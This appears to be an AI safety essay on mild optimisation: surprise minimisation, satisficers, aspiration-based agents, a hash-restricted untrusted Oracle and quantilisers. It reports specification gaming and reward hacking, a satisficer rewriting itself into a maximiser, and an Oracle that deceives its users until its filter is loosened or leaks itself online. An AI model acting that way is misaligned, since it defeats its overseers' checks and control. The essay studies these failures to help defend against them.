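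| Environment | Agent that minimises surprise | Agent that seeks surprise or novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clears rows | Creates more and more different patterns of blocks |
| Humanoid sliding towards a cliff | Braces itself at the edge | Jumps off |
| Butterflies | Catches them | Avoids catching them |
| Maze | Stands still | Reaches the goal |

In the maze, the agent that minimised surprise had in effect found a dark room. Hugessen and colleagues responded by building an agent that can switch between the two objectives. It learns which objective changes the entropy of its experiences the most, relative to a random agent. In the maze, this agent learned to find the goal consistently.

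These experiments are some evidence against Yudkowsky's warning, because an agent that pushed surprise as low as it could often behaved sensibly. Berseth and colleagues suggest that minimising surprise might help when a reward is badly specified, because it discourages unusual behaviour that the designers probably didn't intend. But the agents acted in small environments where the most predictable state was usually a good one. The experiments also measured the surprisal of situations the agents met, rather than of plans they might choose.

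The butterfly game shows how this could go wrong. The agent catches butterflies because they make its surroundings less predictable, and this counts as success only because catching them is the aim of the game. An agent with the same reward in a busy street would have a similar reason to stop people moving, which is a small version of freezing the world to minimise impact.

A designer can also make surprise a small part of an agent's reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did this for an agent that sets energy prices. The reward was

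energy reward + α × surprise reward

where α sets how much surprise counts. A value of about 0.12 worked best, and energy use was more consistent than with the energy reward alone. Berseth and colleagues had also combined the two kinds of reward, and found that a simulated humanoid learned to walk faster and fell less often. The task reward prevents the agent from settling for any state that is merely predictable, as the agent in the maze did.

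### If the measure were exact

Part of the case against minimising surprisal depends on errors in the AI's model. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the bizarre plan would have a surprisal of several hundred bits, and a search for the minimum would never select it.

The least surprising plan would still be statistically odd, but this need not be harmful, as with the airman of exactly average build.

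Correlated qualities could still cause problems, as they did in the search for the lightest bridge. The most probable bridge might have no railings, and no improvement in the AI's probabilities would correct that. But the AI could catch this by separately checking whether the bridge was safe to use.

The warning against choosing the least surprising solution therefore applies most strongly when the AI's model may contain errors and the search is large enough to find them. It applies less to a small, well-understood problem, where people can check the most probable answer directly.

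### Aiming for the average

If the least surprising plan is risky, choosing the plan whose surprisal is closest to the average may not be safer. This is also a search for an extreme, since the AI is now minimising the distance from the average. Suppose it has a million plans, spread evenly between 40 and 60 bits, and the average is 50. Neighbouring plans are about 0.00002 bits apart, so the chosen plan will be only slightly closer to the average than the next closest. That difference is too small to be a useful measure of how ordinary the plan is.

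The AI might also be able to adjust a plan's surprisal without making the plan any more ordinary. In the earlier example, each bolt added one bit to the timber beam's surprisal, so forty extra bolts could raise the bizarre plan from 10 bits to exactly 50.

An AI that minimizes surprise as far as it can might even change the base distribution. Berseth and colleagues note that their agents have a reason to seek out states that will change the model and make later states more likely. Similarly, an AI that measures surprise against the bridges people usually build could grow thousands of living willow bridges so that the next one looks ordinary.

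Avoiding surprise in the long run can also require surprising steps. In another of Berseth and colleagues' games, enemies chase the agent through a house, and it can escape to a safe room through doors whose positions change each time. Agents with an extra reward for exploring learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early on but much less later. This strategy was good in the game, but in the last entry of his list, Yudkowsky worries about a machine that behaves surprisingly because it is trying to be unsurprising.

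Accepting a wide range of surprisals would reduce these pressures. If the AI treats every plan between 40 and 60 bits as equally acceptable, it has no reason to adjust a plan from 45 bits to exactly 50, although it could still gain by adjusting one from 61 bits to 59.

Yudkowsky's list also suggests keeping safety checks separate from the search. A different component would answer a yes-or-no question such as "Is this plan too surprising?", and the AI would not use the answers to shape its plans. Operators would have to take rejections seriously, because if they let the AI keep submitting plans until one passed, it could eventually find a bizarre plan that the check misjudged.

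## Stopping at a good enough solution

Designers can also limit how hard an AI pursues the task itself. Mild optimisation means searching for an adequate solution without continuing to search for the best one. Arbital gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints one car and stops, while an AI that optimises hard might fill whole galaxies with pink cars.

### A goal with a ceiling

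An AI with a goal that one pink car can satisfy still has reason to keep increasing its chance of success. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds no utility. Its expected utility is then the probability that at least one car is pink. Because the AI can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with a probability of 0.999.

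Suppose each car the AI paints has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of not really being pink, perhaps because a camera is faulty. The AI's probability of success is 0.999 with one car, 0.999999 with two, and 0.999999999 with three, so another car always helps a little. Arbital makes the more general point that if there is always a slightly better plan that takes slightly more energy, the AI will use all the energy it can reach.

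Yudkowsky's list of principles gives the example of an animated broom that has to fill a cauldron. If its owner doesn't specify that a 99.9% probability of a full cauldron is just as good as 99.99%, the broom floods the workshop.

### Satisficers

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any solution above a set threshold. If the threshold for the car is an expected utility of 0.95, the ordinary plan passes at 0.999 and the AI may stop there. But the plan that fills galaxies with pink cars might also pass, with an expected utility of 0.99999999. The threshold allows the AI to choose the milder plan but doesn't require it to.

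One plan that meets a satisficer's threshold may be to build a maximiser, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this could be the easiest plan available. Unless other agents punish maximisers, a maximiser's decisions produce at least as much expected utility as a satisficer's. So if a satisficer could reach its threshold by some complicated strategy, it could also do so by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self. Turning itself into a maximiser might be much simpler than working out the strategy for an AI that can rewrite its own code.

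A commenter on the post described a case in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by rewriting itself. Sally needs an expected utility of at least 9 paperclips, and she enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser, she would wait for the 10, and her expected prize would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her threshold.

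Sally could avoid the rewrite by choosing a whole strategy before the toss, but the only strategy that reaches 9 is the maximiser's. Other commenters objected that a satisficer with a good enough plan has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would satisfy it too. In most cases, then, "want" is too strong a word. The satisficer is merely indifferent, but that is still a problem if becoming a maximiser is one of its options. Another commenter proposed building the threshold into the utility function, so that extra paperclips would be worth nothing. Armstrong answered that such an agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, like the AI that keeps painting cars to be more certain.

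### Reflective stability

An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of making decisions. It is reflectively stable if it would also keep making decisions that way when it could rewrite itself or build a successor. According to Arbital, a satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it would accept building another satisficer but may equally accept building a maximiser.

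Forbidding the AI to rewrite itself would not be enough, because it can add optimisation in many smaller ways. At almost any point in its reasoning, taking the top option from a ranked list is as easy as taking a random good one. The AI can also create something else that optimises. A rule against this would forbid even thermostats, since they push part of the world towards a particular state. If the rule exempted simple devices, the AI might be able to assemble something much more powerful from them.

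Effort is a poor measure of mildness for the same reason. A clever enough person who wanted to save effort might build an AI to do the work. Arbital suggests that building another AI could count as mild if the new AI is equally mild, but should not if it optimises harder, however little work it takes to build. Applying this rule requires a way to measure how hard another system optimises, which the page leaves as an open problem.

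### Mild or unsurprising?

Yudkowsky lists mild optimisation and conservatism as separate principles, but they exclude many of the same plans, because hard searches tend to produce strange plans. Mild optimisation limits how hard the search optimises for the goal, while conservatism limits which solutions qualify.

A mild search can find a surprising solution. Suppose the AI considers footbridge designs in random order and stops at the first one that can carry twenty people. There is a one-in-a-million chance that the first design it considers is the living willow bridge. If that bridge can carry twenty people, the AI stops there, having barely searched. Arbital gives a more alarming example, in which a mild optimiser finds a plan that takes little effort but still turns the galaxies into pink cars.

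A hard search can also find an unsurprising solution. Suppose the AI compares ten million timber beams, all built from standard parts, and chooses the cheapest one that passes its strength formula. If the formula ignores rot, the AI may well choose a beam that is just thick enough when new, because extra thickness costs more. A rule against surprising solutions gives little protection here, since every candidate was ordinary.

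Mildness and conservatism also help address each other's weaknesses. Mildness keeps an AI from minimising surprisal. Conservatism could help with reflective stability, because building a maximiser is a very unusual step in a task such as painting a car. But this depends on the base distribution. If AI systems routinely hand their work to other AI systems, building a maximiser might not be surprising at all.

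### Aiming for a set amount

A satisficer can accept a maximiser because its threshold sets a minimum but no maximum. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose goals, called aspirations, can also have a maximum. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) describes the simplest version, in which the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target.

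Their example is a household robot that buys apples. The household eats 21 a week and likes to have 5 in reserve, so if it has x apples left, it asks for 26 − x, and getting more than that isn't better.

The agent can easily hit such a target in a terrible way. It could work out one plan to get as many apples as possible and another to get as few as possible, then choose between them at random, with probabilities that give the right average. Heitzig and colleagues point out that an agent tasked with restoring the Earth's pre-industrial temperature might choose in the same way between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

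Their algorithm instead adjusts the target at every step. In a small version of the apple problem, the agent starts at home with a target of 2.5 apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with a probability of 2/3. It can also stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each action, compute the lowest and highest expected number of apples that the agent could end up with.
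2. Give each action its own target. This is the current target if it lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and another whose target is no lower.
4. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
5. Carry out the action and observe the result. Set the new target at the same relative position in the new range as the action's target had in the old one. Then repeat.

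| Action | Lowest expected apples | Highest expected apples | Action's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent picks walking and staying at home in step 3, it walks with probability 5/6. When it walks, it buys one pack of three apples, so it gets 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples on average.

If the agent picks public transport and staying at home, it always takes public transport, because that action's target is already 2.5, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the agent reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys one pack with a probability of 3/4 and two packs with a probability of 1/4. The average over the whole trip is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

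Heitzig and colleagues prove that the algorithm always meets the original target on average, provided the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, where nothing is left to collect and a target of zero is met automatically. If the agent will meet every later target on average, the probabilities in step 4 and the rescaling in step 5 ensure that it meets the current one too. The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and that the agent can never return to one it has left.

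#### What an average can hide

The guarantee covers only the average. On the trip by public transport, the agent comes home with no apples a third of the time, three apples half the time and six apples a sixth of the time. For a weekly shopping trip this hardly matters, since the errors mostly cancel out over a year. But with a climate there aren't many attempts to average over. The plan with the weighted coin also meets the guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't exclude extreme plans, or a plan to build a maximiser with a carefully chosen probability. Any safety has to come from how the agent picks its actions in step 3.

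Those actions aren't always moderate either. When the target is outside an action's range, step 2 moves it to the end of the range, and the agent then behaves like a maximiser or a minimiser for the rest of the task. This happens in the example when the agent walks, although buying the fewest apples is harmless. Heitzig and colleagues suggest replacing the highest and lowest values with those of two more moderate plans. The agent also wouldn't have to work out the maximising plan to compute the ranges, which is a kind of search that Yudkowsky's list forbids.

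An exact target can also make an agent fail on purpose. An agent that could bring home three apples from the market every time may stay at home one time in six to meet a target average of 2.5. With a target probability of 0.95 for the pink car, an AI whose ordinary method works 99.9% of the time would have to spoil about one job in twenty. A range of acceptable values, which the project also uses, is more sensible. A range from 0.95 to 0.9999 would allow the ordinary paint job and rule out a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success. The designers would need to know roughly how reliable ordinary work is to set an upper limit that doesn't exclude it.

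#### Several measures at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to any number of quantities. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each becomes a region in a three-dimensional space of apples, oranges and cost. The agent has to keep its expected totals inside this region.

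With two measures, the agent first finds three reference plans whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle that contains an acceptable point. Three measures require four plans, and so on. At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely from all available actions, plus one in the direction of each corner. For each candidate, it shifts the target region, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what that candidate can achieve. It then finds probabilities that make the free choice as likely as possible, using the other candidates to offset it so that the average stays inside the original region.

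Dima and colleagues proved that the method works and that most of the computation grows slowly enough to be practical. They could not prove how long it takes to find the reference plans. In experiments on randomly generated decision trees, the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures. The experiments tested only speed in artificial environments, so they don't show how the method would behave in a realistic task.

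Since any good enough solution will do, designers can add safety rules for choosing among them. The simplest is to choose at random, since "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". Another is to favour actions close to a default policy, such as one the agent learned from watching people do similar tasks. This is much like Arbital's conservative planning.

A third rule limits what the paper calls disordering potential, the entropy of the future if the agent acted as unpredictably as it could. When every action has only one possible result, disordering potential is the base-2 logarithm of the number of courses of action still open. An agent with eight courses has 3 bits of disordering potential, and one with about a thousand has about 10. The rule discourages the agent from entering situations where a fault or a change of goal would let it cause chaos.

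Dima and colleagues advise against pushing any of these measures to its minimum. They add them up into a penalty for each action, and make the probability of choosing an action proportional to

e^(−β × penalty)

where β sets how strongly the penalty counts. If β is 1 and one action's penalty is 2 points lower than another's, the agent is about 7 times as likely to choose it, but it may still choose the other. A penalty for departing from the default policy would therefore favour familiar actions without always selecting the most familiar one, which is close to what Yudkowsky asked for.

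### A random answer from an untrusted optimiser

Aspiration-based agents are mild by design. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Simon Fischer (2024) considers the opposite situation, in which people already have a powerful AI, which he calls the Oracle, that optimises hard and may have its own goals. The Oracle takes a description of what makes an answer good and returns an answer that scores well. But there may be many good answers, and the Oracle might choose one that also serves its own goals.

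Fischer proposes ruling out nearly all possible answers at random before the Oracle chooses. An answer that secretly serves another goal has to be very carefully designed, so he expects such answers to be rare. A random restriction could then exclude every dangerous answer and still leave some good ones.

The method has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as good enough, and write a program that can check it.
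2. Choose a large number m. Then randomly select a hash function, which is a formula that assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1 as if by lottery.
3. Ask the Oracle for an answer that is good enough and has been assigned the number 0.
4. Check both conditions before using the answer.

Let S be the number of answers that are good enough, and D the number of those that are dangerous. Each answer is assigned 0 with probability 1/m, so the chance that at least one dangerous answer gets through is at most D/m. Fischer uses Chebyshev's inequality to show that the chance that no good-enough answer gets through is less than m/S. So m should be much larger than D and much smaller than S.

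Suppose 10¹⁸ answers are good enough, a million of them are dangerous, and m is 10¹². Then the chance that any dangerous answer is allowed is at most one in a million. About a million usable answers should remain, and the chance that none remain is also less than one in a million. These bounds hold no matter how intelligent the Oracle is, because it cannot return an allowed dangerous answer if none exists.

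#### Choosing the number

In practice nobody knows D or S, and Fischer admits it isn't clear how to choose m. He expects D and S to differ by many orders of magnitude, because a plan to take over the world is so hard to devise. He suggests estimating S from easier problems with known solutions.

Irrelevant details make the estimate harder. If a dangerous bridge design has twenty bolts that can each face either way, it counts as about a million different answers, and the Oracle can try them all until one is assigned 0. With a million such designs, D rises from 10⁶ to about 10¹², so an m of 10¹² no longer gives any guarantee. Good designs multiply in the same way, so S rises too and a larger m would restore the protection, but the people choosing m have to realise that they need a larger one.

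If the Oracle gives no answer, its users may be tempted to lower m and ask again. A deceptive Oracle could exploit this by claiming to have no answer until m is low enough for a dangerous answer to get through. Fischer suggests comparing several different Oracles, although this would fail if they all followed the same strategy.

#### Are dangerous answers rare?

The commenter Gwern objected that many plans are dangerous even when nobody designed them to be. He imagines asking the Oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan involves setting up databases but omits changing their default passwords, because passwords have nothing to do with cancer. Strangers find the databases within hours, copy the Oracle and put it online. If most workable plans have a flaw like this, a random selection of them will too.

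Fischer replied that removing the deliberate adversary would still be extremely useful. He thought ordinary security failures were easier to defend against, for instance by keeping the Oracle offline and carrying out its plan on other machines. Gwern answered that people connect AI systems to the internet anyway. He also argued that an Oracle might need very little freedom to do harm. For example, if it could make just one choice, it might pick the database with the weaker default security.

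Another reply pointed out that the method gives the Oracle less control than this. If two good enough answers survive the lottery, the Oracle may choose between them, but it cannot decide how they differ, and they will probably differ in thousands of ways unrelated to its plans. This is a good answer to the worry about a single choice, but it doesn't help if flawed plans are common to begin with.

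Fischer accepts that limit. The method is only for goals that most good enough answers would achieve without doing anything dangerous along the way, and he thinks all forms of mild optimisation share this restriction. A different commenter doubted that any plan powerful enough to change the course of AI development would qualify, since most such plans involve technology that could also take over the world. Fischer calls the method a last resort and would prefer that nobody build an untrustworthy Oracle.

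The method also doesn't make answers unsurprising. As m approaches S, only about one good enough answer remains, so the result is close to a uniform random draw from all the good enough answers. A uniform draw from every design that could carry twenty people would be unlikely to produce anything a council would recognise as a footbridge, because there are far more ways to add pointless parts to a bridge than to leave them out. Fischer describes a variant that weights each answer using a base distribution, so that familiar designs are more likely to remain.

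## Quantilisers

A quantiliser draws at random from the best-scoring part of a base distribution, so it favours familiar solutions without always choosing the most familiar one. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, the base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantiliser would then be a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

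### How a quantiliser chooses

A quantiliser needs a base distribution, a proxy utility and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The proxy utility is the score that the AI is given, which matches what its operators want only in part. The quantiliser works as follows:

1. Rank the possible solutions by proxy utility, best first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q. If the last solution would take the total past q, count only the part that fits.
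3. Choose one solution from this top group at random, in proportion to the probabilities counted in step 2.

Suppose the proxy utility of a footbridge is the number of years the AI expects it to last, and q is 1/4.

| Design | Expected life (years) | Base probability | Quantiliser's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone arch | 100 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Steel beam | 60 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Timber beam | 30 | 1/2 | 0 |
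| Rope suspension | 15 | 1/8 | 0 |

The stone arch takes up 1/8 out of the available 1/4, which leaves 1/8 for the steel beam, so the quantiliser chooses between them with equal probability. A maximiser would always build the stone arch. With q = 1, a quantiliser imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser that considers only solutions with nonzero base probability.

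An AI can approximate a quantiliser by sampling when there are too many solutions to rank them all. For q = 0.01, it could draw 1,000 solutions from the base distribution, rank them and pick one of the top ten at random. It doesn't have to calculate any solution's probability.

### The limit on hidden costs

Proxies leave out part of what they stand for. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores as a proxy for education and step counts as a proxy for health. Taylor's main result is that the expected harm that the proxy utility misses is at most 1/q times as large under a quantiliser as under the base distribution.

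Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out a short proof. Let D(a) be the base probability of a solution a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. If a is entirely inside the top group, Q(a) is D(a)/q. If a is on the boundary, Q(a) is no more than that, and if a is below the boundary, Q(a) is zero. So for every solution,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

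Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of a. The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all solutions. This is at most the sum of D(a) × c(a)/q, which is 1/q times the base distribution's expected hidden cost.

For example, if ordinary bridge plans cause an average of £1,000 in unforeseen damage, a 0.1-quantiliser's plans cause at most £10,000 on average, and a 0.01-quantiliser's plans at most £100,000. The averages reach these limits only if all the unforeseen damage comes from the plans with the best scores.

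The sampling version has the same limit. If the AI draws 1,000 plans, a plan with base probability D(a) appears 1,000 × D(a) times on average. The AI then picks one of the top ten at random, which gives each copy at most a 1/10 chance, so the plan's total chance of being picked is at most 100 × D(a).

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. Suppose 99% of ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 5, and the other 1% have a hidden cost of 595. The average is a hidden cost of 1. If the costly plans are also the top-scoring 1%, a 0.01-quantiliser has a hidden cost of 595, which exceeds the limit of 100 that would apply if no plan had hidden benefits. Carey extended Taylor's result to cover such cases, but the limit gets looser as the possible benefits get larger.

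### The best possible guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilisers are optimal when expected hidden costs must be limited. Suppose an AI's designers will accept up to 100 times the base distribution's expected hidden cost, and they want this limit to hold however the costs are distributed across actions. Of the strategies that meet this condition, a 0.01-quantiliser has the highest expected proxy utility.

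To see why, suppose a strategy makes some solution 200 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. All of the hidden cost might come from that solution, which would make the expected cost 200 times as high. A strategy that meets the condition therefore can't make any solution more than 100 times as likely. Within that limit, a strategy gets the highest expected score by raising the best solution's probability as far as possible, then the next best's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantiliser.

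An AI that always picks the same solution has a much weaker guarantee. If there are a million equally likely solutions, always choosing one of them makes it a million times as likely. Carey points out that this affects AIs that add a bonus for imitating people to their proxy utility and then choose the solution with the highest total. In a continuous space, where every exact solution has a base probability of zero, their hidden harm has no limit. An AI that subtracted surprisal from its score and took the best result would have the same problem, so a preference for unsurprising solutions can't replace the random draw.

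Taylor's result assumes that the designers know nothing about the hidden costs except their average in the base distribution, and that any hidden benefits are limited. Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under other assumptions.

| Hidden costs | Hidden benefits | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Limited | Quantiliser |
| Limited | Unlimited | Maximiser or imitator |
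| Unlimited | Unlimited | Imitator |

If benefits are unlimited, huge benefits from solutions the quantiliser never chooses could offset large harms in the top group. The base distribution would then look harmless on average even though everything the quantiliser chose was harmful. This can't happen with an imitator, because it chooses each solution exactly as often as the base distribution does.

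Deciding which row describes a real task takes judgement. The harm from a footbridge failing can far outweigh any benefit its designers forgot to count, so the first row seems reasonable there. Unlimited benefits are harder to rule out for an AI with broad influence over the future.

### Quantilisers and surprise

The limit on individual probabilities also applies to groups of solutions. If all the strange solutions together have a base probability of e, a quantiliser chooses one of them with probability at most e/q. For example, if the only strange solution is the living willow bridge, with a base probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantiliser chooses it with probability at most one in 10,000, however high its score.

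A quantiliser can reduce a solution's surprisal by at most log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. The willow's surprisal is just under 20 bits in the base distribution, and at least 13.3 bits for someone who knows that a 0.01-quantiliser is choosing.

Choosing the most probable solution has the same limit. Suppose an AI's base distribution is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and its proxy utility is the probability of a sequence. A maximiser always returns 100 heads, while a quantiliser picks at random from the sequences with the most heads.

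| Strategy | Fewest heads | Average heads | Average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 0 | 70 | 88.1 |
| q = 0.5 | 70 | 73.6 | 83.7 |
| q = 0.1 | 76 | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| q = 0.01 | 80 | 81.7 | 73.8 |
| q = 0.0001 | 86 | 86.8 | 67.6 |
| Maximiser | 100 | 100 | 51.5 |

With q = 0.01, the quantiliser returns all heads only about three times in a hundred trillion runs. Even an AI that tries to minimise surprisal almost never reaches that extreme if it quantilises. Its results are still unusual, since fewer than 2% of ordinary runs have 80 heads or more.

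This is close to what Yudkowsky asked for. A quantiliser usually picks an option that was fairly likely in advance, but not necessarily the most likely one. It also handles small problems without a special exception. If the base distribution gives 56 a probability of 0.999 as the answer to 7 times 8, and correct answers score highest, a 0.01-quantiliser always answers 56.

A quantiliser also avoids some difficulties with measuring surprise, because it never compares a solution's surprisal with a cutoff. If a description of the timber beam records which way up each of its twenty bolts lies, there are about a million variants of the beam, but their total probability is still 1/2. Likewise, a range of stone footings has the same probability whether the AI measures them by side length or by area.

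But a quantiliser only limits how often it chooses a bizarre solution. Yudkowsky's rule would exclude the willow bridge altogether, whereas a council that ordered 1,000 bridges from a 0.01-quantiliser could have nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one willow bridge, and would need a separate check to rule that out.

### Carey's tests on three games

Carey tested quantilisers on three tasks that allow what he calls specification gaming, in which an AI gets a high proxy score without doing what its designers wanted.

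| Task | Proxy utility | Aim | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Move forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

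The base distribution for each task came from recordings of people playing: 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Carey ranked the recordings by proxy utility, kept the top fraction q, with values from 0.5 down to 0.01, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared the resulting networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a maximiser trained by reinforcement learning.

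The quantilisers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks, but so did plain imitation. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Hopper suited the method because people who leaned further forward also tended to do better at the task. Selecting the recordings with the most lean therefore selected good performances, even though leaning as far as possible led to a fall. Quantilisation didn't help in Video Pinball, which should in theory have been the best case because it was the only task where Carey could rule out hidden benefits. One reason may be that the guarantee applies to an exact quantiliser, while Carey's networks only approximated one from a limited set of recordings. With q = 0.01, they had only about four pinball recordings to learn from.

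### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that receive false rewards. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward, so a maximiser would stay there permanently.

Their quantiliser explores every location, lists those where the observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. It differs slightly from Taylor's version because the threshold is a reward rather than a fraction of the base distribution, and every location on the list is equally likely to be picked.

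The method works well if good locations greatly outnumber corrupted ones. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a fraction f of locations are corrupted, and the threshold is t. Everitt and colleagues assume that good locations are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − t of all locations are on the list. The chance of picking a corrupted one is then at most f/(1 − t). Even if corrupted locations are worth nothing, the expected true reward is at least

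t × (1 − f/(1 − t))

The guaranteed reward is highest when t = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of locations are corrupted (f = 0.001), the agent can expect a true reward of at least about 0.94.

They also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupted, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and the softmax version chooses actions more randomly, favouring those with higher estimated rewards.

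| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupted tile. The quantilisers did much better, but their results varied a lot between runs, because an agent that picked the corrupted tile stayed there. With four goal tiles, an agent should pick the corrupted tile in about one run in five.

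With a single goal tile, all three thresholds allow only the goal tile and the corrupted tile, so each quantiliser should pick the goal half the time and average about 0.45. Only the quantiliser with the lowest threshold came near this. The other two must have departed from the ideal method, perhaps because they learned the rewards imperfectly.

Softmax Q-learning did badly even though it also chooses at random. Everitt and colleagues explain this with an example in which one action leads to a good place and all the others lead to a corrupted place with a slightly higher observed reward. With 100 actions, an agent that chooses randomly among them will nearly always end up in the corrupted place, while one that chooses randomly between the two places will end up there half the time. The base distribution therefore has to reflect real differences between outcomes, not just how many actions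 lead to each one.

### A maximiser with very little to say

One objection to quantilisers is that they are effectively maximisers. A q-quantiliser gets about the same proxy utility as a maximiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits, so if limiting a powerful AI's output isn't enough to make it safe, quantilising isn't enough either.

The argument for this begins with a fixed list of random draws from the base distribution. Suppose q is 1/1,024, which corresponds to 10 bits. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the first 4,096 entries on the list is in the top 1/1,024 by proxy utility. A maximiser can specify that entry's position with 12 bits, so with two extra bits it can almost always do as well as the quantiliser.

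Conversely, a maximiser with 10 bits can pick from only 1,024 solutions. If the base distribution favours solutions with short descriptions, each of the 1,024 has a probability of roughly 1/1,024 or somewhat less. A quantiliser with q slightly smaller than these probabilities will then do at least as well as the maximiser.

But this compares only how well the two agents score. How dangerous they are depends on what the bits select. Ten bits might specify a short computer program that does something drastic, or they might specify which of 1,024 human-written plans to carry out. If one human plan in a million is catastrophic, a list of 1,024 has only about a 0.1% chance of containing a catastrophic plan, so the AI's chance of choosing one is no higher than that, however cleverly it chooses. The same limit, e/q, applies to a quantiliser.

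The objection is therefore right that quantilising adds no safety of its own if the base distribution is dangerous. If the base distribution is good, the comparison with a maximiser is reassuring, because a maximiser limited to 1,024 ordinary plans isn't very dangerous.

### Many decisions in a row

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly when they make many decisions. If an AI uses a 0.1-quantiliser for each of ten decisions, it can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the base distribution.

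This is not a problem if the hidden harms of the decisions add up. Each decision then does at most ten times the usual harm on average, so the total is also at most ten times the usual. But some decisions are dangerous only in combination. For example, an AI might buy ten commonly bought chemicals that together make an explosive. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's idea of applying the rule to every subtask, because a very unusual plan could consist entirely of ordinary-looking steps.

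The AI could instead quantilise once, over complete plans. This would raise the probability of any plan by a factor of at most 1/q, however many steps the plan had. But an AI usually can't write a complete plan in advance, because it has to react to what happens.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) suggests a way to build a plan step by step without losing this limit. The AI chooses a target distribution over complete plans. It samples the first action according to that action's probability under this distribution, then samples the second action given the first, and so on. If buying one chemical makes another purchase dangerous, the second draw takes this into account. But calculating the probability of each first action may be nearly as hard as considering all the complete plans at once.

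Choosing randomly among complete strategies can also be less protective than it seems. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where many strategies lead to a single corrupted location. An agent that picks at random from the highest-scoring strategies may then only be choosing between routes to the same false reward. They propose grouping strategies by where their rewards come from, so that a random choice spreads the risk across locations, but they say this method needs too much data and computation to be practical.

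### Dangerous base distributions

A quantiliser's safety depends heavily on its base distribution. If 1% of human plans for a task are disastrous, and these plans score well, a 0.01-quantiliser could choose a disastrous plan every time. The upper bound on the probability of disaster, e/q, would be 0.01/0.01 = 1.

If most footbridges in the base distribution shared a flaw, a quantiliser would probably reproduce it, even with q = 1. It would make a rarer flaw more common if the flaw improved the score, for example by making bridges cheaper.

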